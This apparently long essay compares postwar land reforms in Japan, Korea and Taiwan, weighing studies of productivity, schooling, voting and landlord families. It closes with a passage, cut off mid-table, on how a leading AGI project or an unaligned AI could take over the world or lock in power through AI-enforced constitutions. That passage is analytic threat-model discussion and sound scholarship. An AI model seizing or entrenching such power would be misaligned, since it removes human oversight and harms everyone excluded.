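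In municipalities where owners farmed more of the land, farmers bought more tillers and more young people left. By Kitamura's estimates, an increase of 6 percentage points in the share of land farmed by owners, which is how much municipalities typically differed from the average, meant about 6 extra tillers per 1,000 farm households. The average was about 40 in 1960 and 80 in 1965. The same increase lowered the share of the population aged 15 to 19 by about a tenth of a percentage point. Kitamura's headline figure, a 792 percent increase in tillers, is misleading because farmers had almost no tillers in 1950, so any increase looks enormous. It also appears to describe a rise of about 45 percentage points in the share of land farmed by owners, much larger than the typical difference.

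These effects are small, but the reform raised the owners' share by 32 points in the average municipality. If the relationship holds over that larger range, the reform added about 30 tillers per 1,000 households, a large part of the total in use by the early 1960s.

The amount of rented land a landlord could keep depended partly on his prefecture, so neighbouring municipalities on opposite sides of a prefectural border could have similar land and people but different shares of owners. In this comparison too, the side with more owners bought more tillers and lost more of its young people.

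Most of those who left were daughters and younger sons, since the eldest son normally inherited the farm. Kitamura finds no strong evidence that they went on to further education. They more likely learned their skills on the job in factories and shops. Farm incomes also grew faster between 1960 and 1965 in places with more owners, though no comparable income figures exist from before the machines arrived.

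Kitamura suggests that owners bought more machines because ownership made them more willing to improve their farms and gave them land to offer as security for a loan. The effect on tillers was larger where more farmers belonged to cooperatives, their main lenders. Lower rents were probably not the reason, since the remaining tenants also paid very little by then. Rent had fallen from about 42 percent of farming costs in 1937 to 6 percent in 1956. If Kitamura is right, the reform took away one source of credit, as Ramseyer says, and opened another.

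Kawagoe and Kitamura can both be right, because they measure different things. A mechanical tiller replaces workers without necessarily adding rice, so it can raise output per worker without raising output per hectare. But the clearest economic benefit in Japan came from letting people leave the land, which is nearly the opposite of Studwell's "large garden" theory that reform gives them a reason to work it harder.

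### Korean counties in 1933 and 1960

Korea should be the best case for the incentive argument, since its tenants gave their landlords a share of the crop. Kim and Lee compare rice yields in 125 southern counties in 1933 and 1960. Counties with 10 percentage points more tenancy in the late 1930s had about 5 percentage points more yield growth, after allowing for differences between provinces, population growth and starting yields.

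The measurements are twenty-seven years apart, and in that time Korea went through the Pacific War, division, two rounds of official land sales, many private sales and the Korean War. Anything in those years that favoured the counties with many tenants would look like an effect of the reform.

The adjustment for starting yields causes a more serious problem. If one county's yield was 10 percent below another's in 1933, it grew by about 9 percent more by 1960, nearly closing the gap. Some of this catch-up was probably real, as poorer counties adopted better methods, but some of it must be measurement error. The 1933 yields come from a colonial survey of 3,587 households, all tenants or part-owners, with fewer than 30 per county on average. If a few unlucky households made a county's yield look 10 percent too low in 1933, its growth up to 1960 would look about 10 percent too high.

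The 1933 differences had almost disappeared by 1960, so the main result is essentially that counties with many tenants before the war had high yields in 1960. The reform may explain this, but landlords may also have bought the best rice land, as Japanese owners did on the fertile plains. Those counties would then have had high yields even without the reform, and the survey covered too few farms to correct fully for soil quality.

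The effect also seems too large to come from incentives alone. In the average county, tenants farmed 61 percent of the land. If each percentage point of tenancy added as much growth as the comparison implies, abolishing tenancy would have raised yields there by almost 40 percent. Kim and Lee's model of the Korean farm economy, which estimates the effect of better incentives directly, gives a gain of only 9 percent.

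In the model, farmers differ in skill, and tenants keep half of what they grow on rented land. The simulated reform gives them land in proportion to what they were already farming, caps each holding at three hectares and bans renting. Output rises because former tenants work harder when they keep the whole crop, but the cap and the ban reduce it by stopping the best farmers from expanding. The gain is larger than the loss because more than 80 percent of farm households had been renting some land and only about 2 percent of farms were above the cap.

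The effect on productivity depends almost entirely on the share of the crop that tenants kept before the reform. In Kim and Lee's model, the reform reduced productivity when tenants had been keeping 80 percent. They compare this result with a 2020 study by Tasso Adamopoulos and Diego Restuccia, which found that land reform in the Philippines had lowered productivity. A similar reform could therefore raise output in one country and reduce it in another, depending on the kind of lease it abolished.

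Even 9 percent may be too high for Korea. The model assumes that a new owner kept every extra sack of rice, but he also owed the government a land income tax. If officials based the tax on the actual harvest, it weakened the incentive to work, just as a landlord's share did. The yearly payments for the land did not have this effect, because they were a fixed quantity of grain.

### Schooling in Korea

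In the average southern county, the share of children in primary school rose from 22 percent in 1938 to 61 percent in 1955. Kim and Lee think the reform contributed, because families that had been too poor to pay for school could now afford it. In their data, counties with 10 percentage points more prewar tenancy saw primary enrolment rise by 0.3 to 1 point more. The link is statistically weak, and even if it is real, tenancy in the average county would explain only about 2 to 6 points of the 39-point rise.

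The link with secondary enrolment is somewhat stronger. In 1955, 23 percent of secondary-age children were enrolled, compared with less than 2 percent across all of Korea in the mid-1930s. Kim and Lee write that secondary enrolment was 0.2 to 0.26 percentage points higher for every 10 points more tenancy, but the results in their table imply just over one point. There are no county figures from before the war, so they have to assume that secondary enrolment had been close to zero everywhere.

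In their model, the reform more than triples the income of landless families and raises the share of their children in primary school from almost none to 21 percent. But landowning families with low farming skills, who had been living partly on rent, lose about a fifth of their income, and primary enrolment among their children falls from 42 to 33 percent. Across all families, the reform accounts for roughly a third of the rise in primary enrolment up to 1960 and 7 or 8 percent of the rise in secondary enrolment.

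Former tenants probably did not have this extra income by 1955. Taxes and land payments together had taken more of the harvest in the early 1950s than the old rent had, and many farmers were still behind with their payments. Families may have sent children to school because they expected to be better off later. Landlords may also have paid for some of the schools, since many moved fields into school foundations to keep the land out of the reform. This would have raised secondary enrolment most where landlords had owned the most land, which is the pattern Kim and Lee found.

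### Sugar land and private land in Taiwan

Kim and Wang study Taiwan's two land transfers separately, using records from about 250 townships between 1950 and 1961. They could not simply compare townships that transferred a lot of land with those that transferred little, because the townships where the state took the most private land already had more industry and better infrastructure and would probably have changed faster anyway.

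Their solution, a method called instrumental variables, is to find an "instrument", something that affected how much land a township transferred but did not otherwise affect its harvests. Suppose that townships where Japanese owners had held 10 percentage points more of the land later transferred 5 points more of it, and that their rice yields grew by an extra 4 percent. If the old Japanese holdings could have affected yields only through the transfer, then each extra point of land transferred raised yields by 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8 percent. Other differences between the townships don't bias this estimate as long as they are unrelated to the instrument.

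Kim and Wang use the share of each township's land that was Japanese-owned in 1941 as an instrument for the sale of public land. Small farmers had worked this land much as they worked Taiwanese-owned land, and before the reform yields had been growing at similar rates in townships with more and less Japanese-owned land. Their instrument for the transfer of private land is based on the limit of about three hectares on what a landlord could keep. It compares townships where many estates were just above the limit with townships where more were just below it. Both instruments strongly predict how much land changed hands.

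The two transfers had very different effects on the average township:

| | Public land, sold mainly from 1951 | Private land, transferred in 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of farmland transferred | 8% | 16% |
| Households owning all their land | up 7 points | up 24 points |
| Rice yields | up 6% | no detectable change |
| Size of the median farm | almost unchanged | 0.3 hectares smaller |
| Jobs | relatively more in farming, fewer in manufacturing | more women in manufacturing |

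The sale of public land explains at most a sixth of the growth in rice yields. Kim and Wang detect no contribution from the transfer of private land, which was larger and is better known.

Even the gain on public land probably came mostly from farmers switching from sugarcane to rice, rather than from the incentives of ownership. The state-owned Taiwan Sugar Corporation had given its tenants advances that effectively obliged them to grow cane. After the first rice crop of the year, a farmer could plant either a second rice crop or sugarcane, which takes about a year and a half to mature. Sugar prices were low, so many farmers switched to rice once the land was theirs. In Hualien county, only 6 percent of the company's former land was still planted with cane in 1953. Planting a second crop also tends to improve the yield of the first, because the farmer ploughs and manures the field more often.

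The government could presumably have achieved much of this by letting the company's tenants plant what they liked. The extra rice also displaced some sugar, which brought in 40 to 60 percent of Taiwan's export earnings in the 1950s. There are no township records of sugar production, so Kim and Wang cannot subtract the lost sugar from the gain in rice.

The finding that the private transfer did not raise yields fits the theory, which predicts no gain where rents are fixed. Kim and Wang suggest that yields also failed to rise because the transfer left farms too small. Their estimates imply that it cut the median farm from 0.5 hectares to 0.2. They calculate that a 0.2-hectare farm would grow 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed even one adult.

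That calculation mistakenly multiplies the weight of the raw harvest by the calories in cooked rice, which is mostly water. With the calories in uncooked rice, the harvest would feed about two adults. This is still too little for most families, but many farmers also grew a second crop.

The fall in farm size is surprising because the law sold tenants the fields they were already farming, which alone should not have made any farm smaller. In Korea, where tenants also bought the fields they worked, farms shrank only slightly. Kim and Wang cite Zhao-Yong Chen, a Taiwanese scholar who suggests that breaking up jointly owned land left small, irregular plots, but this hardly seems enough to explain why the median farm shrank by more than half.

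Their second instrument also may not represent the whole transfer. It depends on the three hectares that landlords could keep, but about 70 percent of the private land came from joint owners, most of whom had no such allowance. The result probably applies better to land taken from individual landlords than to the larger area that families had owned together. It is still good evidence against the claim that breaking up landlords' estates produced a jump in yields.

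Kim and Wang attribute the change in jobs to small farms no longer being able to use all of a family's labour. They argue that women left first because families treated men as the main earners. Many of the women went into textiles. Factory work gave Taiwanese women more independence, so the change could have mattered a great deal socially even if families were acting out of need. But when Kim and Wang add further controls for differences between townships, they no longer detect an effect of the private transfer on the balance of jobs between farming and industry.

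Few people in the average township moved from farming into industry during the 1950s. The share of jobs in farming and other primary work fell by 17 percentage points, but nearly all of that shift went to services, and industry's share rose by only one or two points. Neither transfer had a clear effect on education within the township, although enrolment seems to have risen in neighbouring townships.

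### From townships to national growth

Kim and Wang think fertiliser and a new rice variety probably raised Taiwan's yields more than the reform did. Farmers nearly doubled their use of chemical fertiliser between 1950 and 1961, from 0.24 to 0.44 tons a hectare, and American aid paid for much of it. In 1956 the government's advisers introduced a rice variety that had produced 10 to 20 percent more in field trials. In a podcast interview reposted as *what really fueled east asian miracle* (2025), Oliver Kim says that their findings bring Taiwan closer to the experience of land reform elsewhere, and notes that the reform's success had been useful propaganda for the KMT.

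Studwell could reply that the reform made the other improvements possible, since new owners may have been readier than tenants to buy fertiliser. Nobody has township figures on fertiliser use, so the available records cannot settle this. Kim and Wang did find little sign that the farmers' associations, which distributed fertiliser and credit, grew faster where more land had changed hands. *How Asia Works* also credits a set of policies that governments introduced at about the same time. *What Studwell got wrong*, an essay on the book, objects that such a theory is very hard to test as a whole.

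Comparing townships can also detect only those effects that were larger in some places than in others. If land reform had calmed the whole countryside and so raised investment and yields by 10 percent in every township, the comparison would show no effect, because townships that transferred a lot of land would have gained no more than those that transferred a little. The comparison can also overstate the benefits of reform. If a reformed township attracts workers from the one next door, it will look successful even though the country has gained nothing.

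When a young woman left her family's farm in Aomori for a factory in Tokyo, the village records showed her departure but not the value of her work in the city. Kitamura therefore used a model of the whole economy to estimate the gains from such moves. In the 2018 version of the study, the total gain from 1955 to 1974 was about 12 percent of Japan's output in the single year 1974, or about 0.6 percent of that year's output for each of the twenty years.

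The 2022 version examines a narrower case, in which farming remained as short of capital as it was before the war. Kitamura estimates that output per worker would then have been about 1 percent lower each year between 1947 and 1965. In 1965 alone, the difference was worth about 327 billion yen, almost as much as the government had spent on the entire reform at 1965 prices. The same paper also gives a figure of 16 percent, but this is the loss from keeping all the prewar obstacles to production, including many that had nothing to do with land.

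By these estimates, the reform was an excellent investment but a minor cause of growth in an economy that was expanding by more than 9 percent a year. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions and include only the effects that Kitamura built into it.

The largest possible effects are political, and no comparison of townships could measure them. Kim and Wang mention the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that a more equal distribution of wealth made it easier for governments to pursue growth instead of favours for a few rich families. They also suggest that the KMT might have lost Taiwan without the support it gained in the villages. The island might then have come under communist rule or had a Taiwanese government, and in either case its economy could have developed very differently.

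## What the reforms did to elections and to landlord families

Chiang and colleagues wanted to know whether land reform in Japan and Taiwan had worked as American officials hoped, by making former tenants loyal to anti-communist governments. They used township records to check whether places that received more land later voted differently. This comparison cannot establish whether land reform saved the KMT.

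### Japan's election of 1955

In a study of 6,408 Japanese villages, towns and cities, the share of households that received land averaged 49 percent. In the 1955 general election, two conservative parties, the Liberals and the Democrats, ran against the Socialists and the Communists. Where the share of households that received land was about 25 points higher (one standard deviation), the two conservative parties won 1.47 points more of the vote and the Socialists won 1.52 points less. The Communist vote hardly differed.

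The reform might have gone further in places that were already conservative, so Chiang and colleagues also looked at the votes of April 1947, just before most of the land changed hands. Those votes barely predicted how many households would receive land, and adjusting for them lowered the estimated conservative gain slightly, from 1.67 points to 1.47. The check is imperfect because tenants had known about the new law for six months and had already elected their land committees. If some tenants had already changed their votes in response, the adjusted estimate would understate the reform's effect.

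A bigger problem is that the measure partly reflects how rural a place was, since a town with few farmers cannot have many land recipients. The comparison adjusts for population density and for whether a locality was a village, town or city, but not for how many of its people farmed. If farmers everywhere moved towards the conservatives after 1947 for some other reason, such as rice prices, some of that movement would look like an effect of land reform.

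Chiang and colleagues also used flat land as an instrument, since plains had more tenancy and therefore more land to transfer. The estimated effect on the conservative vote became four to six times larger, and the effect on the Socialist vote about three to four times larger:

| Method | Conservative vote, one standard deviation more reform | Socialist vote, one standard deviation more reform | Conservative vote, implied effect of the reform in the average locality |
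|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, adjusted for 1947 votes | +1.5 points | −1.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Plains as instrument | +6.0 points | −4.3 points | +12.0 points |
| Plains as instrument, adjusted for coast, rivers and rainfall | +8.6 points | −6.2 points | +17.2 points |

The larger figures are valid only if plains affected votes solely through land reform, which is hard to believe. Plains also had better rice land, easier transport and closer markets, and any of these could have made their voters more conservative. If geography affected votes only through land reform, adjusting for distance to the coast, distance to rivers and rainfall should have barely changed the estimate, but it raised the estimate by more than 40 percent. The direct comparison is safer to rely on, though it may also be slightly too high.

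An effect of that size cannot explain decades of conservative rule. In the average locality, the conservatives' share of the vote rose from 55.7 percent in 1947 to 68.8 percent in 1955, and the reform would account for less than a quarter of the rise. Much of the rest came from the disappearance of a centrist party and other small groups. The Socialists also gained slightly. The conservatives finished almost 45 points ahead of the Socialists in the average locality, and without the reform they would still have been about 39 points ahead.

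The two conservative parties merged later in 1955 to form the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed for the next 38 years. Farmers' votes counted for more than these figures show, because rural districts had more seats per voter as people moved to the cities. But the study covers only one election, at the start of that period. Land reform probably added somewhat to a majority that was already safe.

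There is even less evidence that land reform stopped communism in Japan. The Communists won nearly a tenth of the national vote in January 1949, when the transfer of land was well under way. They lost most of that support after they turned to armed struggle in the early 1950s.

### The sons of tenants

A 1955 national survey recorded the party preferences of 2,014 men and their fathers' occupations. Chiang and colleagues compared tenants' sons aged 20 to 45 with other men of that age, excluding landlords' sons. Tenants' sons were 6 percentage points more likely to prefer a conservative party and 5 points less likely to prefer the Socialists. When the comparison also excluded the sons of owner-farmers, some of whose families had received land too, the conservative gap grew to 11 points.

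They see the larger gap as stronger evidence that the effect passed from one generation to the next, but the evidence is thin. The comparison group now consisted of men whose fathers had not farmed at all, so the gap may largely reflect a difference between the countryside and the towns. The survey also doesn't record whether a tenant father received land, and it took place only about six years after most of the transfers, when some of these sons were farming the new land themselves.

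### Votes in a one-party state

The earliest Taiwanese election results that Chiang and colleagues could use are from 1972, nearly twenty years after the reform. They combined four elections, two in 1972 and one each in 1975 and 1980. The KMT's vote share in a township was about half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of households that had received land, and about 0.7 points lower for each additional point that had lost land, although the second estimate is less certain.

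In the average township, 18 percent of households had received land and nearly 10 percent had lost it. The recipients would have added about 9 points to the KMT's vote share, and the losers would have taken away about 7. The 2-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern suggests that both groups remembered what had happened to them, but it is weak evidence that the KMT gained votes overall.

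It is also unclear what a vote for the KMT meant. Martial law banned real opposition parties, and critics could stand only as independents with little money. The KMT watched the elections closely and often manipulated them. In the 1972 race for county magistrates, about 60 percent of townships had only a KMT candidate, yet the party's recorded share there averaged 61.5 percent, which suggests that the figures partly measure turnout or spoiled ballots. The results look much the same without the uncontested townships, but this doesn't show that voters in the others were free to choose.

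New owners also had practical reasons to stay on good terms with the KMT, which reorganised the farmers' associations in the same years as the reform. Luo (2025) finds in *Redistributing Power* that the party more easily drew new owners into these associations where the reform had redistributed more land. A farmer who depended on an association for next season's fertiliser might have voted for the KMT whatever he thought of the party.

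### Gratitude, markets or stability

Chiang and colleagues consider three reasons why receiving land might have changed how people voted. New owners may have been grateful to the party that gave them land, or owning property may have made them believe in free markets. They may also have wanted stability, because they could lose their new land in a political upheaval.

Gratitude for land reform may help explain why Japanese farmers supported the conservatives. One objection is that every major party had backed the reform and a Socialist, Tetsu Katayama, was prime minister when it began, so grateful farmers should have rewarded the Socialists at least as much. But when Katayama left office in March 1948, the state had resold only about 15 percent of the land it would eventually transfer. Most tenants received their fields under the conservative prime ministers who followed him, and may well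 have credited them. Gratitude is an easier explanation in Taiwan, where the KMT carried out the reform alone.

Chiang and colleagues tested the other two explanations with Taiwanese surveys from 1984 to 1992. People in townships with more recipients were no more likely to agree that everyone benefits when the rich earn more, or that company profits are the best way to raise living standards. But the researchers report that these people were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic. The link was stronger among people over 50, who were old enough to remember the reform. The researchers conclude that land made people want stability.

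Chiang and colleagues describe this evidence inconsistently. They report that answers ran from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, but on that scale their results would mean that people in townships with more recipients were *more* tolerant of opposition. They may have reversed the scale before calculating, in which case their conclusion stands. The size of the effect is also unclear. If the share of recipients runs from 0 to 1, as in their voting results, even a township where every household received land would differ from one with no recipients by less than 0.02 points on the four-point scale.

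The wish for stability is still a plausible explanation for the votes, and the sociologist Ronald Dore suggested something similar about Japanese farmers in 1958. But self-interest could explain the votes just as well. Both ruling parties went on helping small farmers after the reform, which gave those farmers a reason to keep the parties in power. Chiang and colleagues cite research on Italy, where the Christian Democrats gained votes for decades in areas with land reform, probably because rural organisations and favourable policies continued there. The surveys did not ask farmers about this.

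### What landlord families kept

The reforms ended most landlords' income from rent, but their families could still have educated children, useful friends and a good name. These advantages can matter a great deal. In mainland China, the Communists took landlords' property without payment and persecuted their families for decades. Yet *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) finds that people whose grandparents belonged to the elite before the revolution now earn 16 percent more than others and have 11 percent more years of schooling. Landlords in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan suffered far less, so their families probably kept at least some of their advantages too.

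Evidence on Japanese families is mostly indirect. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (Kumanomido, Otani and Takayasu, 2025) uses directories of prominent people to show that many members of the elite had built their careers in their home prefectures, while others had moved to the big cities. Families without a son often adopted one to take over the business. The directories end in 1939, so they show only that prominent families had ways to pass on their position before the reform.

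The Tsushimas had been among the largest landowners in Aomori prefecture, and they kept their influence after losing their estate. They sold their mansion in 1948, but Bunji Tsushima, the head of the family and elder brother of the novelist Osamu Dazai, had become governor of Aomori in 1947 and later sat in the Diet. Few landlords had started with as much wealth or such good connections, so the payments that former owners won in 1965 are better evidence of landlords' influence as a group.

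### Korean bonds and Japanese factories

South Korea's government hoped landlords would use their land bonds to buy the factories the Japanese had left behind. President Syngman Rhee said in December 1948 that landlords had to exchange their land for money before Korea could have industry.

Few landlords managed this. Park cites an estimate that late payment and low official grain prices cut the real value of their compensation to about a quarter of what the law had promised. The average landlord received bonds for 30 suk of rice, or a little over four tonnes, too little to buy a factory. Many had fled to the port of Busan during the war and sold their bonds to pay for food. A newspaper described a street there full of unlicensed brokers shouting for people to buy.

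The people who bought the bonds did much better. If the government accepted land bonds at face value for a factory priced at 100 million won, a businessman who had bought the bonds at 30 percent of face value could get the factory for 30 million. According to Park, the head of the Doosan group paid for a brewery partly with bonds he had bought at that price. The founders of the companies that became SK and Hanwha also used land bonds to help pay for their first factories. Buyers used more than half of the bonds to pay for former Japanese property, and the bonds covered about 43 percent of the price of the companies.

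Landlords with large holdings were not much more successful. About 3,400 were eligible for a government scheme to help them move into business, but only 181 applied and 20 succeeded. A survey of 418 large landlords in the south-western Honam region found that 47, or 11 percent, had become industrialists. In Jeonju, five large landlords jointly bought a textile factory with two-thirds of their bonds. None of them had run one before, so they left it to employees who had worked there under the Japanese. They then found they also needed cash for wages and materials. Within a year they had handed the factory to another company and lost their bonds.

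Korean writers disagree about whether the reform helped create industry. KDI, a state economic research institute, concludes that the reform added no industrial capital at first, but that the sale of Japanese assets eventually produced a new class of industrialists. Park goes further and argues that the landlords' capital became industrial capital even though the landlords did not become capitalists. This overstates the role of the bonds, because the factories already existed and the bonds only helped determine who got them and how cheaply. That may still have greatly affected who became rich in South Korea.

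Founding schools gave landlords a safer way to keep their position. Under a special law of 1951, school foundations that the government had approved by April 1950 received three times the yearly crop for their land, twice what an ordinary landlord received. They were also exempt from the deductions that reduced large landlords' payments, and could take half their payment in the form of former Japanese property. A landlord who had put his fields into a school in time could remain a respected local figure as its founder. The number of private universities grew from 10 in 1943 to 49 in 1953, although Park cannot tell how many were founded because of these rules. Many landlords who failed in business still educated their children well.

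### Who ran Taiwan's privatised companies

The KMT government claimed that its reform had benefited landlords as well as tenants, and that the landlords' shares in four state companies had brought new money into industry.

The compensation was worth much less than it appeared. Zhao-Yong Chen calculates that a landlord who sold all his bonds and shares within six months got less than half the official price for his land. If he kept them for ten years, he was left with shares worth far less than his former land.

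Interest rates explain part of the loss. The bonds paid 4 percent, while Taiwan's banks charged about 12 percent after inflation in the 1950s and private lenders about 27. When issued, a bond of 100 sacks repaid in ten equal yearly payments would have been worth about 70 sacks to someone who could lend at 12 percent and about 41 to someone who could lend at 27 percent. Landlords who needed money quickly had to sell their bonds to people who could lend at such rates.

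After 1954, members of the prewar local elite dominated the boards of the four companies, rather than landlords who had received shares for their land, according to a 2021 book by Sao Yang Hong that Kim and Wang cite. But the two groups overlapped. Lin Po-shou, the first chairman of the privatised cement company, came from the Lin family of Banqiao, one of the island's greatest landowning families. So the shares probably helped a few families that already had money and business experience. Other landlords may have entered industry on a smaller scale, as another Taiwanese historian has suggested.

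Taiwan's landlord families kept some political power despite the land reform. Most prominent Taiwanese of the time came from such families, and Liao and Chu describe how they kept their hold on the provincial government. From December 1949, Taiwanese politicians normally ran its departments for civil affairs and construction, which handled land and town planning. One of them, Yang Chao-chia, became head of civil affairs in January 1950 after the assembly's protest, and then tried to obstruct the land reform. Luo finds that landlords also kept influence in the farmers' associations, because the KMT could replace the leaders but could not fully control who joined.

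Many landlords also kept much of their land. *Taiwan’s Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle* (Huang 2015) points out that the 1953 law affected only about a fifth of private farmland. The small joint owners probably lost the most relative to what they had owned.

### Did the reforms open up politics?

The argument that the reforms changed elections starts with the tenant's dependence on his landlord. Before the war, a tenant who angered his landlord could lose the fields his family lived on. Once he owned them, he could vote, complain or stand for office with much less fear. Japan's small owners later defeated the government over the green belt, and the ruling party had to keep earning their votes.

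*Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater, 2018) argues the opposite, that authoritarian governments redistribute wealth to weaken rival elites and make ordinary people depend on the state. Taiwan fits this well. The KMT took land from the only group of Taiwanese who could have organised against it, then tied the new owners to associations it supervised. If Chiang and colleagues are right, the reform also made its beneficiaries more suspicious of opposition parties just as Taiwan was becoming a democracy.

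South Korea fits neither account neatly. Cho Bong-am, the minister behind the first draft of the land law, won 30 percent of the vote against Rhee in the 1956 presidential election, and Rhee's government executed him in 1959 on a false charge of spying. The reform did not protect Cho or keep Rhee in power. Rhee fell in 1960 after mostly urban protests against a rigged election.

Land reform freed farmers from their landlords in all three countries, but whether farmers could use that freedom in national politics depended on their government. In Japan, several parties competed for their votes, and the conservatives won most of them. In Taiwan, farmers had no legal opposition party to choose until the late 1980s, so the reform mainly helped the KMT govern. It also left families who had lost land with a lasting grievance, and by the 1970s voters in the areas where many of these families lived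 seem to have been less willing to support the party.

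## Who could impose a settlement with advanced AI, and what has been proposed

No government or company today has the power over the world that MacArthur had over Japan. Some researchers think that whoever first builds AGI might gain such power.

An AGI could do nearly all human work, including AI research, so it could help build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Researchers call a very fast version of this process an intelligence explosion. They call its result superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

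### How the first AGI project could end up ruling

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets out the argument in a short research note, *AGI and World Government* (2026). Any AGI project has to decide whose orders its AI will follow and what the AI should do when its written rules are unclear. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word. The board would then control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped build.

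If an intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence while its rivals had much weaker AI. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Its founders would decide what happened to the world, even if they had never wanted to rule it. Nobody could force them to give power back, though they could choose to, for example by publishing the AI so that anyone could run it.

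This argument assumes that the builders can make an AI pursue the goals they choose. Researchers call this the alignment problem and have not solved it. If the builders failed, the AI itself might take over.

Forethought calls its list of powers speculative and the note a work in progress. It also describes a future in which not much happens, because AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and real-world effects arrive slowly enough for governments to cope.

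The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and mostly confined to one project. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, with one three months behind. The leader is 19 percent more capable if AI capability doubles once a year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. If the doublings keep getting faster, the gap widens until the slower project is no longer a serious rival.

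A lead in software also has to become a lead in factories, weapons and electricity. Building up all three takes time, and a rival could use that time to catch up, steal the AI or threaten war.

Close competition is another reason for doubt. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that five companies control about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That is concentrated enough to shut out most countries, but with five large rivals, one is less likely to pull far ahead. Competition also pushes companies towards the explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes automated AI research as the core business plan of Anthropic, a leading AI company, which expects to lose to its rivals without it.

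Nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be, so nobody can rule out one project dominating the world, though this is far from the only plausible result.

### Who should be in charge

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely builder of advanced AI to end up ruling, because its own government could watch it and seize it. A government project would not face that risk, but other countries could threaten war or cut off parts needed to make chips. A group of governments would be the hardest to stop, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside it.

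Forethought nevertheless recommends a group of governments. By its own reasoning, this raises the chance of a world government but would make that government better. Company rules were not designed for political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. If one member of a coalition turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought also expects governments to take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners.

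Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how few people can control an AI company. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's filing of 26 October 2026 gives the seven co-founders a single, jointly held share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything. A trust with five seats elects most of the board, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders lose their special vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If Anthropic ever had the power that Forethought describes, about a dozen people would control that power.

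Three of Forethought's other recommendations concern the settlement itself:

- Democratic countries should run the project, with fixed votes weighted roughly by size. Otherwise a country could gain votes by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones.
- The arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The countries behind Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way.
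- Countries left out should receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will later violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

Forethought holds these views weakly, and they apply only so far as the world-government scenario is a real possibility. It argues for leaving out other countries partly because the United States would be very unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. That is a strange way to measure fairness, because it makes excluding most of humanity seem unimportant.

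The recommended end date and promises to outsiders are useful only if somebody can enforce them, and in this scenario nobody outside the project could.

### A constitution that an AI enforces

AI might itself enforce a settlement. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape. Under the preferred definition, a society can be locked in even if its rulers are able to change it, as long as they are almost certain not to.

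MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It designs all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, to stop anyone building AIs that do not, and to consult the constitutional AGI when a case is unclear.
3. It stores copies of that AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
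4. It regularly restarts an untouched original to check that the working copies, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

Suppose the constitution promises every person an equal income, and a century later someone asks whether a digital copy of a human mind counts as a person. Human judges would have to guess what the founders would have thought. The AI institution could instead start several copies of the original AGI, brief each one differently on what had happened since, and let them argue and vote.

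Keeping the AGI itself unchanged is the easy part. If three stored copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point, and a computer uses the majority version, the chance that the result is wrong is about three in a million. The computer can then repair the faulty copy before another one fails.

Keeping its behaviour unchanged is harder. Voting among many AIs removes random drift, but not a mistake they all inherited from the same original. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about storing values or fending off enemies. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't show they have found every source of drift. A very cautious institution could avoid new questions by halting progress in technology and philosophy, which is partly why they are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions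 of years. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely feasible than not, if no aliens arrive.

These claims are about what would be possible with AGI and most of the world's economic and military power behind the institution. People might not want to build the institution. They might also use the same methods to protect something flexible, such as a basic set of rights or a rule that voters can change everything except their right to vote.

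A ruling group would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period has a 95 percent chance of success, the leaders have a slightly better than even chance of getting through 13 of them, which would take almost 82,000 years. If the risk of failure also halves each time, they have about a 90 percent chance of never losing power. The result depends mostly on whether leaders can use each period to secure one twice as long, which no past government has done many times in a row.

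This result raises a problem for Forethought's temporary arrangement, because ten years in charge of superintelligence might be long enough for the members to ensure that the renegotiation favored them.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Countries might get better terms by agreeing before one of them is ahead. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares this to insurance, which you have to buy before lightning strikes your house. As long as neither the United States nor China is sure who would win, each should prefer a guaranteed share of the future to an all-or-nothing gamble.

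A simple model shows why a deal becomes less likely. Suppose each side values resources at the square root of their amount, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country with an even chance of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above 25 percent.

| Chance that country A wins | Smallest share A would accept | Smallest share B would accept | Left to bargain over |
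|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
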